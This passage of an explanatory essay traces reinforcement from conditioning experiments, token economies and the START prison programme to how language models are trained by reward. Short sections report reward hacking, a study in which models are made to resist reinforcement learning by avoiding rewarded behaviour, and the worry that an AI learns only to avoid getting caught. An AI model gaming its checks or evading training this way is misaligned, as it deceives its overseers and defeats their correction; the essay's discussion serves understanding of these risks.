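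Since a surprise certificate did no harm, the problem was drawing in order to get one. Lepper and his colleagues suggested that a child who draws for a prize comes to see the prize as the reason for drawing, and so has less reason to draw without one. The promise got the children to draw for the visitor, but it left them less inclined to draw when no prize was offered, so it was a poor way to make them keep drawing.

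Behaviourists objected that this experiment did not test reinforcement, because nobody had shown that one certificate made the children draw more often. Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce later combined 96 experiments in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994) and concluded that reward does not reduce interest overall and that praise increases it. They found that interest fell only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing the task, and they described that effect as minimal.

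In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 studies and reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Cameron and Pierce. They looked at how much people chose to continue an activity after the rewards stopped. Rewards for taking part lowered this by 0.40 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ. Rewards for finishing lowered it by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28, while positive feedback raised it by 0.33. They criticized Cameron and Pierce for mixing dull tasks with interesting ones, since a reward can hardly destroy interest that was never there.

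In 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko analysed dull and interesting tasks separately and found that rewards increased people's interest in the dull ones. Tangible rewards still reduced interest in the interesting tasks if people expected them and they depended only loosely on performance. The two sides therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, though they still disagree about rewards for good performance, which Cameron and her colleagues found harmless or helpful. The average effects are moderate, and some rewards increase interest. But a controller who pays people for something they already like doing runs a real risk of having to keep paying them to do it.

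### Rewards and the reward function

In the experiments with the children's certificate and the rats' pellets, the experimenters controlled what the subjects received but not what it was worth to them. AI researchers use the term "reward function" for the rule that turns what happened into a score. A rat's reward function is largely innate, so sugar reinforces whatever the rat did to get it and pain discourages whatever led to it. An experimenter can decide whether the rat gets sugar but not whether sugar is rewarding, and so controls the rewards but not the reward function. The developers of an AI system, by contrast, write the reward function themselves.

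A controller can still exploit a reward function that he cannot rewrite. Starving a pigeon makes grain more rewarding, and pairing a click with food makes the click rewarding too. Both methods work because a hungry pigeon already finds food rewarding. If a person finds a certain kind of life unbearable, a controller can threaten something worse or offer compensation, but neither makes the life itself more bearable.

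In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, says he believes that people acquire their goals and preferences largely through reinforcement learning during their lives. He also accepts the evidence that personality depends considerably on genes and, leaving aside abuse and neglect, very little on how parents bring up their children. He reconciles the two by arguing that parents, though they hand out rewards, do not control the ones that matter most.

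Byrnes compares the enjoyment a child gets from defiant thoughts with parents' praise for good behaviour. The enjoyment comes at exactly the moment of the defiant thought, and it is always rewarding. Praise is often misdirected, since parents cannot see thoughts and may praise a child who has misbehaved without getting caught. The child may also be indifferent to the praise or even dislike it. In Byrnes's illustration, the inner reward might come 3,000 times a day and the praise a few times. He made up these numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the comparison is persuasive without them because it rests mainly on where the reward comes from and how precisely it matches the thought or behaviour being rewarded.

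Byrnes also doubts that childhood training usually persists once the parents are gone. He thinks that people go on learning and settle into whatever suits their own reward functions among the people around them. Over a long life, they move house, change jobs and fall in love, so they have many chances to discover that they prefer something their parents discouraged. As evidence, he mentions that the effects of parenting style fade in adulthood, that many people behave differently with their families and with their friends, and that almost everyone took up mobile phones without being prepared for them in childhood. He grants exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

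This is strong evidence that ordinary parents cannot mould a child at will, but weaker evidence about a controller with more power. Studies of ordinary families compare parents who all let their children go to school, make friends and eventually leave. A controller who prevented all that would also prevent much of the later learning that Byrnes describes. One reader of his essay raised the related doubt that parents influence what a child tries in the first place, and that there are so many possible ways to live that a person may never try the ones that would have suited them better.

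### Why punished children come to have morals

Parents do seem to achieve something harder than obedience, since most children who get into trouble for stealing grow up to think that stealing is wrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, discussed how this happens in a chatroom conversation published in 2023. Yudkowsky expects that training a very capable AI system to behave well will fail to give it good motives.

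Alexander began with a child whose parents punish it for stealing. From the punishment, the child could learn either "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". A few people seem to learn only the second rule, but most acquire some real aversion to theft. Alexander asked whether evolution has prepared human beings to learn the moral rule from punishment, and whether an AI system without that preparation would learn only to avoid getting caught.

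Yudkowsky answered by comparing a moral upbringing to cold weather, which makes some animals grow thicker fur. The cold does not contain the instructions for making fur, and not every animal responds to it this way. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs more innate machinery than one that always has it, because it must also detect the cold. In his view, a moral upbringing similarly selects and assembles parts that human children already have, such as a tendency to wince when someone else drops a rock on their own foot. He thought the Soviet Union had failed to raise a "new man" because the upbringing it gave children called for parts that human beings do not have.

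Alexander proposed another explanation that needs no innate morality. A five-year-old who wants a cookie tries two rules, "steal only when nobody will notice" and "never steal." Small children are bad at judging when they will get caught, so the first rule keeps ending in punishment and the second works better. The child settles on the second rule and never tests it again, even as an adult who is much better at hiding things.

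Yudkowsky replied that the Soviets had believed in such a "Skinner-box model" of people, and that their failure had refuted it. He also cited the Wason selection task, in which people are shown four cards and must say which ones to turn over to check a rule, such as that any card with an even number on one side is red on the other. Most people get this wrong, but they do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. A common explanation is that people have an innate ability to detect cheats. When Alexander asked what made him so sure, Yudkowsky's final answer was "the entire field of experimental psychology".

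Several commenters on the conversation found this weak. Byrnes thought the drinking rule may be easier simply because it makes sense, so people can guess what it forbids without understanding how "if" works. He suggested testing the rule that nobody should put a hand on a hot stove, which doesn't involve cheating. Another commenter tried this on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time. It failed the standard version ten times out of ten and got the stove version right nine times out of ten. A language model has no evolved cheat detector, so doing better with familiar rules does not require one, although people might still have one. A third commenter objected that it is very hard to tell from people's behaviour which parts of their minds are innate.

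The Soviet example is also weaker evidence than Yudkowsky claimed. Soviet children also got rewards from parents, friends and the black market, and no official controlled their rewards as Skinner controlled a pigeon's grain. Byrnes's distinction suggests that the project could have failed even if people learn all their values by reinforcement. The state could change what happened to children who shared, informed or worked hard, but the children's own reward functions determined how much they liked the results. The failure is therefore consistent with both Yudkowsky's innate parts and Alexander's clumsy cookie thief.

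Both explanations could be partly right. Children may have feelings that make honesty easy to learn, and may also get caught so often that honesty is the simplest policy. Either way, punishment alone does not determine which rule the child learns. The rule also depends on something parents do not control, which is what the child is born with in Yudkowsky's account and how bad the child is at stealing cookies in Alexander's.

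## Communities, wards and prisons run on reinforcement

From the 1960s onwards, some of Skinner's followers tried to arrange people's rewards far more deliberately than parents or Soviet officials had, in communes, mental hospitals, prisons and a residential school. Their power ranged from that of a commune, whose members could leave, to that of a federal prison unit where inmates needed months of good behaviour to earn a daily shower. If earlier attempts at control had failed only because they controlled too little, the programmes with more power should have had better results.

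### Communities people could leave

About three dozen communities took *Walden Two* as their model in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Living Walden Two* (Kuhlmann, 2005), which draws on interviews with founders and leading members. Most failed, and some never got past the planning stage. A recurring problem, Kuhlmann found, was that nearly everyone wanted to be a gentle guide like Frazier and hardly anyone would accept anyone else's guidance.

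The novel may have attracted founders who wanted to be in charge. Its readers see the community on a tour led by Frazier, who designed it, so those who admire it enough to found one are likely to want his job. The fictional community needs only a handful of Planners, but in a group of a dozen enthusiastic readers, everyone might want to be one. The real communities also began with adults who had been raised elsewhere, so they could not rely on early training as Frazier did.

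Twin Oaks began in Virginia in 1967 as a Walden Two community. It later gave up behaviourism but kept labour credits and a modified version of the Planners and Managers. The credits reward work with leisure, but they are also a fair way to share chores and make sense without a theory of behaviour. Los Horcones, founded in Mexico in 1971, kept the behavioural science but dropped the Planners, and its members have worked out their own form of government by experiment. Skinner said in 1989 that Los Horcones came closest to the engineered utopia he had imagined.

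According to the Wilson Quarterly's review of Kuhlmann's book, the surviving communities' success was almost a measure of how far they had moved from Skinner's blueprint. That fits Twin Oaks better than Los Horcones. Two communities are too few to show whether behaviourism helps or harms a commune, and people who disliked either place could leave. Los Horcones shows that people who want to live by Skinner's principles can do so for decades, but it is much weaker evidence of what those principles would do to someone who didn't want to live by them.

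### Token economies on hospital wards

Long-stay mental patients were much less free to leave. At a state hospital in Illinois, the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin set up what became known as a token economy, in which patients earn tokens for particular acts and later exchange them for things they want. They rewarded acts that were necessary or useful for living in the hospital, as they describe in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics* (1965). To find rewards, they observed what patients often did when free to choose, then made the chance to do those things depend on the chosen acts. The tokens bridged the delay between the act and the reward, as a click does in dog training.

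They tested the tokens' effect by taking them away and then restoring them. A summary by the Behaviorist Book Club reports that patients' everyday skills improved quickly with tokens, declined without them, and recovered as soon as the tokens came back. When the staff stopped giving tokens for the ward jobs that patients preferred and gave them for less popular jobs instead, all but one patient switched jobs immediately.

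The psychologist Edward Opton quoted that last result with some scorn. In *Institutional Behavior Modification as a Fraud and Sham*, he wrote that in plain English it means patients would not do one menial job for nothing when somebody offered to pay them for another. His complaint about the jargon is fair, but the result still has some value because it shows that people with severe mental illness respond to pay much as anyone else does, which a hospital might well have doubted.

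In the on-and-off design, the evidence that tokens cause the behaviour is that it declines when the tokens stop. If the patients had kept working without tokens, the treatment would have been better, but Ayllon and Azrin would have had weaker evidence that it worked.

Opton thought the same problem would continue after patients left the hospital. He pointed out that most reports of success described behaviour inside the institution, where staff controlled the rewards, and that most had no comparison group. Patients whom a hospital has long ignored tend to improve when anyone gives them concentrated attention, with or without tokens. He also noted that behaviourists had particular reason to expect failure after discharge, because if people's present surroundings control what they do, a patient who returns to the old surroundings should return to the old behaviour. Ayllon's answer was to make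 the token economy as much like the outside world as possible.

Azrin later tried changing the outside world instead. *The Community Reinforcement Approach* describes a treatment he designed for people with alcohol problems, in which family, friends and employers strongly reinforce staying sober. Therapists also help patients find enjoyable activities that don't involve drinking and teach them any skills they need for these. If the treatment works, the rewards continue without the therapist. In contingency management, by contrast, the rewards come from a clinic, which gives vouchers or prizes for drug-free urine samples, and this raises the question of what happens when the rewards end.

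Other hospitals took up token economies. The longest-lasting one ran at Camarillo State Hospital in California, according to *The Token Economy*, a short history that traces the method to Skinner's utopian ideas as well as his experiments. An American panel on schizophrenia treatment still recommends token economies for long-stay patients. *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia* lists the conditions: staff should avoid punishment, patients should have basic amenities, and the tokens should come alongside medication and other therapies. The benefit it describes is better behaviour in hospital, particularly among withdrawn and unmotivated patients.

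Schools use tokens too. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites analyses that found large average effects in classrooms, but also an evaluation that did not rate the method a best practice because the studies were too weak. In a review of 96 published token economies, only 18 reports described every main part of the procedure well enough for others to repeat it.

A token economy also has to reinforce its staff. At El Peral, a Chilean hospital with about 3,500 patients and very few nurses, a programme that had begun with some thirty patients was collapsing by the late 1970s. A former nurse recalls in *Psychiatric Experiments with "Community" Under Dictatorship and Authoritarianism* that the psychologists began to complain and finally left. The remaining nurses and occupational therapists had to continue the rehabilitation work while patients died of hunger, cold and infection. The hospital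 nominally controlled almost everything in its patients' lives, but it could not reliably feed them, let alone deliver a reward at the right moment.

### START

Prisons can watch people more closely than most hospitals. The US Bureau of Prisons began using reinforcement in 1965 with boys at a training school in Washington, who earned points for schoolwork and exchanged them for snacks, clothes and games of pool. The Bureau's director, Norman Carlson, told Congress that the boys spent more time on their lessons and learned more. His testimony appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *Behavior Modification Programs in the Federal Bureau of Prisons* (1974).

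In September 1972 the Bureau tried similar principles on grown men at its medical centre in Springfield, Missouri, in a programme called Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training, or START. It took men whom other prisons had been keeping in isolation, mostly for repeated violence. Carlson said they averaged 21 disciplinary reports. Six had received further sentences for murders they committed in prison.

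GAO's *Behavior Modification Programs*, a 1975 review by the auditors who work for Congress, describes the method:

1. A new arrival spent a week at an orientation level, in conditions much like the isolation he had come from.
2. If he agreed to take part, he started to climb through eight levels.
3. Every day the staff marked him acceptable or unacceptable in twelve areas, from hygiene to work.
4. He moved up after enough good days. The first level took 20. The seventh took 30, including 20 in a row among the last 25.

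Prisoners who reached higher levels got better pay, more showers, more time out of their cells and the return of forfeited time off their sentences. A man who did well throughout could finish the program in eight or nine months.

START turned ordinary things into rewards by first withholding them, much as Skinner made grain rewarding by keeping his pigeons hungry. A man at the lowest level could have a Bible and his hometown newspaper, but not *Ebony*, Marxist books or the centre's educational material. He got two showers and two hours of exercise a week. The unit had one officer for every two prisoners, and the staff continually monitored what the men did and said to each other.

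Several men refused to take part. A refuser stayed at the lowest level, but the staff would normally transfer him after a year, so a man who could stand the conditions that long could outlast the programme. Others took part, but the staff had no room to house the levels separately, and men at the bottom shouted abuse at those who were doing well and urged them to fight the programme. An officer could promise an extra shower next week, but the other prisoners could punish cooperation within seconds, and Skinner's work on timing suggests that the faster consequence had more influence.

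One prisoner, Eddie Sanchez, tried to take a guard hostage. In a newspaper article of the time, *Prisoners Fight Behavior Mod*, now in the Ann Arbor District Library, he called the attempt "solely political" and said he wanted the public to step in for prisoners in such programmes. Skinner had expected people to resist force much more than reward. START's designers emphasised rewards, but a prisoner may reasonably see being given a radio or a daily shower as the end of a punishment.

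The Bureau sent 23 men to START over 18 months and counted ten as having completed it, including three who had reached only the upper levels when the programme closed. By August 1974, six of the ten had adjusted acceptably. The other four were back in long-term isolation, two of them after six months in an ordinary prison. The START manager thought ten was a significant number because almost everything else had failed with such men. Carlson added that most of the prisoners the Bureau had rejected for the programme were still in isolation. They are a poor comparison, though, because the Bureau had rejected them for a reason, and GAO criticised the Bureau for not using a proper control group.

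Several prisoners sued over their transfer to START. The court appointed three experts whom both sides trusted, including Azrin. One was generally favourable to START, another was generally unfavourable, and the third approved of the design provided that prisoners volunteered. In February 1974, before the judge had ruled, the Bureau announced that it would close the unit because too few prisoners qualified and it needed too many staff. The Bureau had planned for at least 30 men, but the unit never held more than about half that many. GAO calculated that START cost about $46 a day for each man, against $21 for other prisoners at the centre. The lawsuits may also have influenced the decision.

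In *Clonce v. Richardson*, decided in July 1974, Judge John Oliver of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri held that moving a man into a programme like START without a hearing violated his right to due process. Because START no longer existed, he dismissed the other questions, including whether it was cruel and whether prisoners had a right to withdraw. He wrote that it forced a man to submit to procedures designed to change his "mental attitudes, reactions and processes". But he also found that its goal was to fit men for life in an ordinary prison, not for society. That goal required some general control, since the men had to behave in a different prison, but guards would still be watching them there.

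The Bureau did not always use the methods it prescribed. Its rules called for a similar system of goals and privileges at the penitentiary in Marion, Illinois, but GAO found no levels and few goals there. The staff had no special training, and a prisoner just had to behave himself for about a year. Officials had put 134 men there, 51 of them solely because of a work stoppage. Opton argued that closed institutions will use any method in this way, because a small staff needs docile inmates and can call whatever produces docility a treatment. The Marion case supports this argument, but a few bad programmes are not enough evidence for his further claim that serious abuse is inevitable.

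### Opposition from outside the prisons

The phrase "behavior modification" frightened people partly because it covered so much. Friedman's *Legal Regulation of Applied Behavior Analysis in Mental Institutions and Prisons* quotes a *New York Times* writer who complained that it could mean anything from brain surgery to the conditioning in *A Clockwork Orange*. Norman Carlson, director of the federal Bureau of Prisons, denied that the Bureau ever used brain surgery, electroshock or heavy doses of tranquillisers. Judge Oliver received more mail about START, the Bureau's behavior modification program, than about all his other cases in the previous twelve years combined, and most of the writers did not believe Carlson.

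In 1974 the US Senate's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights published a report on behaviour modification. According to the Office of Justice Programs' summary (1974), the report found that the federal government was heavily involved in the field and that many agencies were funding or taking part in research without effective review or standards. The subcommittee was worried about how such methods might affect individual freedom. Its findings concern oversight and are not evidence that the methods worked.

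Former prisoners and mental patients also confronted behaviour analysts at a conference in Reston, Virginia, that the Alicia Patterson Foundation described. One psychiatrist asked why the people receiving all this help were so strongly against it. A discussion group proposed teaching behaviour modification to inmates so that they could use it for "counter-control". It also raised the idea of paying a guard a $1,000 bonus for every inmate from his block who stayed out of trouble for a year. The bonus resembles Skinner's idea that controllers should have to live with the results of their control. By contrast, the staff of START gained nothing in particular if a man did well after he left.

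Some prisons still use reinforcement in a milder form. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* describes an Italian programme in which sixteen men could each earn a sticker for a day without aggression, self-injury or damage to property. Every evening the staff asked the men how they had behaved, praised accurate answers and corrected mistakes. The praise rewarded honesty, but only about behaviour the staff could check.

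### Electric shock at the Judge Rotenberg Center

Matthew Israel set up an association to promote Walden Two in 1966 and started a commune in Massachusetts the following year. The commune failed, and he tried again without lasting success. He later founded what is now the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, for children and adults with developmental disabilities or severe behavioural problems. Some of them wear electrodes that give a painful shock to the skin when they hurt themselves, attack someone or do something else the staff want to stop. A photograph with Axios' *Court overturns FDA ban on school's use of electric shock devices* (2021) shows a teacher in class wearing the transmitters that trigger the shocks.

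This is punishment, which Skinner generally opposed. He thought people under threat learn to avoid the punishment instead of learning to behave well. The center says it uses the shocks only on clients who have tried all other treatments without success. Critics, including the United Nations, have called the practice torture.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first proposed a ban on the shock devices in 2016. ProPublica's *FDA to Massachusetts Group Home* reported that the agency accused the center of underreporting harm, relying on flawed studies and misleading families about the alternatives. When the FDA made the ban final in 2020, between 45 and 50 people were still receiving shocks, according to WGBH's *FDA Bans Shock Device Used for Aggressive Behavior on Mentally Disabled Patients* (2020). Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS, a law firm's newsletter,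 explains that the FDA cited weak evidence that the devices work and risks including depression, fear and burns.

A federal appeals court overturned the ban in July 2021 by two votes to one, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021). The judges held that the FDA had exceeded its authority by banning the devices for aggression and self-injury while allowing doctors to use them for other conditions, such as addiction. Their decision did not depend on whether the shocks do any good. The FDA proposed a new ban in 2024 and planned to finish it in May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026), but it missed that date too. The shocks were still legal in early June, and *FDA Misses Deadline to Ban Electric Shock Devices* (2026) put the number of residents affected at 54 out of 347.

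### Why the technology of behaviour stalled

Time reported in 1971 that Skinner was certain a "behavioral technology" could shape people as predictably as a chemist controls a reaction. In practice, the programmes mostly controlled behaviour that staff could observe. Ayllon and Azrin could move nearly a whole group of patients from one job to another by changing which job earned tokens. The evidence for general control is much weaker. The best evidence is the six START graduates who settled down, and some of them might have done so anyway. None of these programmes tested whether it had changed anyone's motives, since patients earned tokens for work and prisoners earned good days for conduct that staff could see. The communes offer one hint about motives, because many members still wanted to be in charge even though they admired a novel in which people are trained not to want power over others.

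The results did not clearly improve as the controllers gained power. The staff of START controlled far more than the founders of any commune, but they provoked far more resistance from prisoners, the courts and the public. Resistance is one explanation for why Skinner's technology of behavior was never achieved. It explains the prison results well and helps explain why so many communes failed. It explains the hospital wards less well, since patients there readily worked for tokens and the trouble began when the tokens stopped.

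Another explanation is that people meet too many different situations for anyone to gather enough data about them. Skinner could change a pigeon's schedule and see the effect within minutes, and a single bird could peck tens of thousands of times in a session. According to GAO's figures, the 23 men in START spent a total of about 190 months there, which amounts to fewer than 6,000 daily ratings. The staff kept revising the level system during that time, so the ratings do not all describe the same programme. Psychologists could in principle pool the results of many programmes, but they would need to know what each one had done, and most published accounts of token economies leave some of that out. A whole society is harder still to study, because there is only one to experiment on and it changes during the experiment.

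This explanation is difficult to test, and it may be too kind to Skinner, because it assumes that his principles would have been enough if he had had the data. His followers can also say that nobody has run the real experiment, which would control all of a person's rewards from birth. They are right, and law and decency are good reasons not to run it. But even an unopposed planner would have to wait some twenty years to see how the first children turned out, and could correct the method only once or twice in a working life.

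## How reinforcement trains an AI system

Reinforcement learning grew out of Thorndike's law of effect, and its simplest version can be written in one line. A language model can write thousands of answers in an hour, and a program can score them just as fast, so an AI developer does not have to wait twenty years to see how a subject turns out.

### From the law of effect to Sutton and Barto

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing sketched a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no rule for what to do, it would choose at random and record the choice provisionally. A pain signal would cancel the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent.

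In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a player of noughts and crosses out of matchboxes. Each box stood for one position in the game and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. Michie chose the machine's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game he rewarded or punished the machine by adding beads to the boxes it had used or taking beads out, so moves that had led to wins became more likely. If a box ran out of a colour, the machine could never make that move from that position again, even if it was a good one.

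The beads determined the probability that the system would choose each possible action in each situation. Researchers now call this set of probabilities a policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of the field as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Few people studied learning by trial and error in the 1960s and 1970s, and many who thought they were studying it had built machines that learned from correct answers instead. Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton, at the University of Massachusetts, took it up again around 1980. Their learner gets a score for what it did but isn't told what it should have done. ACM (2025), the computing society that gave them its Turing Award for this work, traces the approach to observations from psychology. Their best-known method deals with rewards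 that come long after the acts that earned them. The system learns to predict how much reward is coming, and a rise in the prediction reinforces its latest move, much as a click reinforces a dog's behavior before the food arrives. According to ACM, such algorithms now best explain many findings about dopamine in the human brain.

### The update rule

Nobody could keep a matchbox for every text that a language model might receive. The model's weights have to do the work of all the beads, so training has to change the weights. The basic rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is:

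> change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

- The **action taken** is what the model actually did, such as the reply it wrote.
- The **gradient of the log-probability** is a list with one number for each weight. The number is the rate at which the logarithm of the reply's probability rises as that weight rises. Adding a small multiple of this list to the weights makes the reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the reply less likely.
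- The **reward** is the score that the reply received.
- The **baseline** is the score to be expected, often an average of other scores. A reply that beats the baseline becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.
- The **learning rate** is a number, usually very small, that sets the size of the step.

A common reply gets more updates than a rare one because the model produces it more often. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of a reply's probability divides each update by that probability, which exactly cancels this advantage. Belomestny and colleagues call this the log-derivative trick. With it, the updates point on average in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

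Suppose a model can give only two replies, A and B. It assigns each a number, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. A's probability is 1/(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is A's logit minus B's. The logits start equal, so each reply has a 50% chance. A gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0, the baseline is 0.5, and the learning rate is 1. To keep the example simple, the rule changes the logits directly.

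1. The model gives reply A. Reward minus baseline is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
2. For A's logit the gradient is 1 minus A's probability, or 0.5. For B's logit it is minus B's probability, or −0.5.
3. Multiplying, A's logit rises by 0.25 and B's falls by 0.25. The gap is now 0.5, which gives A a probability of about 62%.
4. The model gives reply A again. The gradient is smaller this time, about 0.38 and −0.38, because A is already the likelier reply. The gap grows to about 0.88, and A's probability rises to about 71%.

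If the model had given reply B in the first step, the result would have been the same. B scores 0.5 below the baseline, so the rule lowers B's probability exactly as much as it would have raised A's. In the second step, drawing B would have raised A to about 75%, more than drawing A does, because B is now the less likely reply and the rule makes a larger change after a less likely reply.

Without a baseline, training can be very erratic. Suppose the rewards were 101 and 100. A single draw of B, the worse reply, would multiply its gradient by 100 and make B almost certain. The errors would average out, but only over a great many small steps. With a baseline of 100.5, the example runs exactly as before.

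A real reply consists of hundreds or thousands of pieces of text. Its log-probability is the sum of the pieces' log-probabilities, so one score changes the probability of every piece. The algorithm also changes weights that the model uses for every other question, so rewarding one reply alters replies to other prompts in ways that nobody can predict from the rule alone.

### Behaviour that never occurs

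The rule applies only to actions the model has taken. If a reply has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each attempt, and the model makes 10,000 attempts, the chance that it appears even once is about 1%. In the other 99% or so of training runs, the size of the reward makes no difference because the reply never appears.

Shaping helps here as it did with pigeons. Suppose the same behaviour can be built in three steps, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of appearing once the previous one is established. The chance of all three appearing at once is one in a million. If the trainer rewards each step separately, each takes about 100 attempts on average to appear, or about 300 in all, plus the attempts needed to make each step common before moving on. A trainer can do this by starting with easy problems or by giving partial credit. Either way, the scoring has to count half-finished behaviour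 as progress.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that language models can be made to resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the behaviour it is meant to reward. Peter and Lola resist Dr Lawrence's conditioning in a similar way in William Sleator's novel *House of Stairs*, by refusing to hurt anyone.

A trainer of language models can also get around the problem in a way Lawrence could not, by writing examples of the missing behaviour and training the model to predict them, as it learned to predict other text in pretraining. The model then produces the behaviour often enough for reinforcement to work.

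### Training from people's preferences

Few people could say whether a polite, useful answer deserves a score of 6.2 or 6.8, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is built on such comparisons. In its standard form it has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every reply a score, and the gap between two scores stands for the chance that a person would prefer the first reply. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 73%.
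4. The original model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the update rule, usually in a more elaborate form, changes the original model's weights.

The people therefore judge only a sample, and the reward model extends their judgements to millions of replies that nobody reads. Developers can also have another AI system make the comparisons in the second step.

A preference carries little information. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers one answer because it deals with an unusual case that the other overlooks. The training uses only the preference, not the reason for it. If the better answer is also longer, the judge's choice is equally good evidence that people like long answers, and only further comparisons can distinguish the two explanations. An earlier chapter raised the same doubt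 about what praise had taught the child who owned up to a broken window.

The method can still make a great difference. Tayal and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human preferences, outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion, when judges rated how well each model did what they asked. GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often continued a request without answering it. Preference training made answering the usual response, without giving the small model more knowledge than the large one.

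### Training on answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can score the model's answers without a judge. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning each time, and the program scores each attempt 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise.

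The baseline is often the average score of the model's attempts at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Trainers therefore want problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they have to supply harder ones as it improves. Skinner did much the same when he trained a pigeon to raise its head, gradually increasing the height it had to reach to get food.

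The program checks only the result, but the update applies to everything the model wrote on the way there. A pointless detour in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the useful steps, as a pigeon's turn around the cage supposedly did when food happened to follow it. Over enough attempts, this mostly corrects itself. A detour that makes no difference appears about as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in its likelihood roughly cancel, leaving reinforced the behavior that goes along with success.

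Reinforcement rewards a model for passing a check, even if it passes in a way the trainer did not intend. This is called reward hacking. Tayal and colleagues describe a software repair agent for which the project's tests are, in effect, the reward function. If the tests are incomplete, a program can pass them without doing what its users need. The update rule cannot prevent reward hacking, because a score of 1 has the same effect on the calculation however the model got it.

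### How far a reward can move a model

A reward model is reliable only for replies fairly similar to ones people have judged. If training pushes too hard for a high score, the model may start giving strange replies that score well but that nobody would like. Developers therefore often penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. They maximise the average reward minus β times the drift, where β is a weight they choose. The drift is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model.

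The best policy under this arrangement has a simple form:

> new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward/β)

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total. So reward − β × log(new probability/old probability) must be the same for every reply, and rearranging this gives the formula.

In one example, the starting model shows a behaviour 1% of the time. That behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.2. The behaviour's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148, which raises it from 0.01 to 1.48. Everything else keeps its weight of 0.99, so the behaviour's new share is 1.48 / 2.47, or about 60%, which makes it the usual behaviour but not the only one. Raising its share to 100% would earn more reward, but the larger penalty for drift would outweigh the gain, and the total (reward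 minus penalty) would fall from about 0.18 to about 0.08.

The result depends heavily on β. At 0.1, the same behaviour rises to more than 99%, while at 1 it stays below 3%. The result also depends on the behaviour's starting probability. With β at 0.2, a behaviour that starts at one in a million rises only to about 0.015%, and one that starts at zero stays there. The formula describes the ideal result of training, and a real run may fall short because the model never produces the rare behaviour.

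Direct preference optimisation, one of the training methods that Tayal and colleagues list, uses the same formula in reverse. It calculates a reply's reward from how much training has raised the reply's probability. Developers can then adjust the model's weights directly from people's choices between replies, without a separate reward model.

### Where this matches operant conditioning

| | Pigeon in a chamber | Language model in training | Match |
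|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Grain makes the preceding act more frequent | A score above the baseline makes the reply more likely | Yes |
| What can be reinforced | Only acts that the bird performs | Only replies that the model produces | Yes |
| Signals | A green light makes pecking likely | The prompt affects which replies are likely | Yes |
| Carry-over | Training with one colour affects pecking at similar colours | Training on one prompt affects replies to others | Yes, roughly |
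| Deprivation | Grain works because the bird is hungry | The score works without any need to satisfy | No |
| How the change happens | The bird's nervous system changes in response to food | An algorithm changes the weights directly | No |
| Delay | One second weakens the effect | A score can come hours later with the same effect | No |
| Starting behaviour | Inheritance and the bird's own life | Mostly pretraining on text | No |
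| When rewards stop | Pecking dies out | Nothing changes while the weights stay fixed | No |

A pigeon stops working for grain once it is full, but a model has no such limit on points. The baseline has a slightly similar effect, since a model that scores 1 every time learns nothing from another 1. This is more like expecting the reward than being full. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a similar rule for Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns only to the extent that events differ from what it expected.

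Reinforcement is also more certain in a language model than in an animal, because the algorithm changes the weights directly. Skinner had to find out by experiment whether grain reinforced a given bird's pecking. In a language model, a small enough step is mathematically guaranteed to raise the probability of a reply that earned more reward than the baseline. The rule has no equivalent of the appetite that set the Brelands' pig rooting. But the trainer still has to find out by experiment what else the step has changed.

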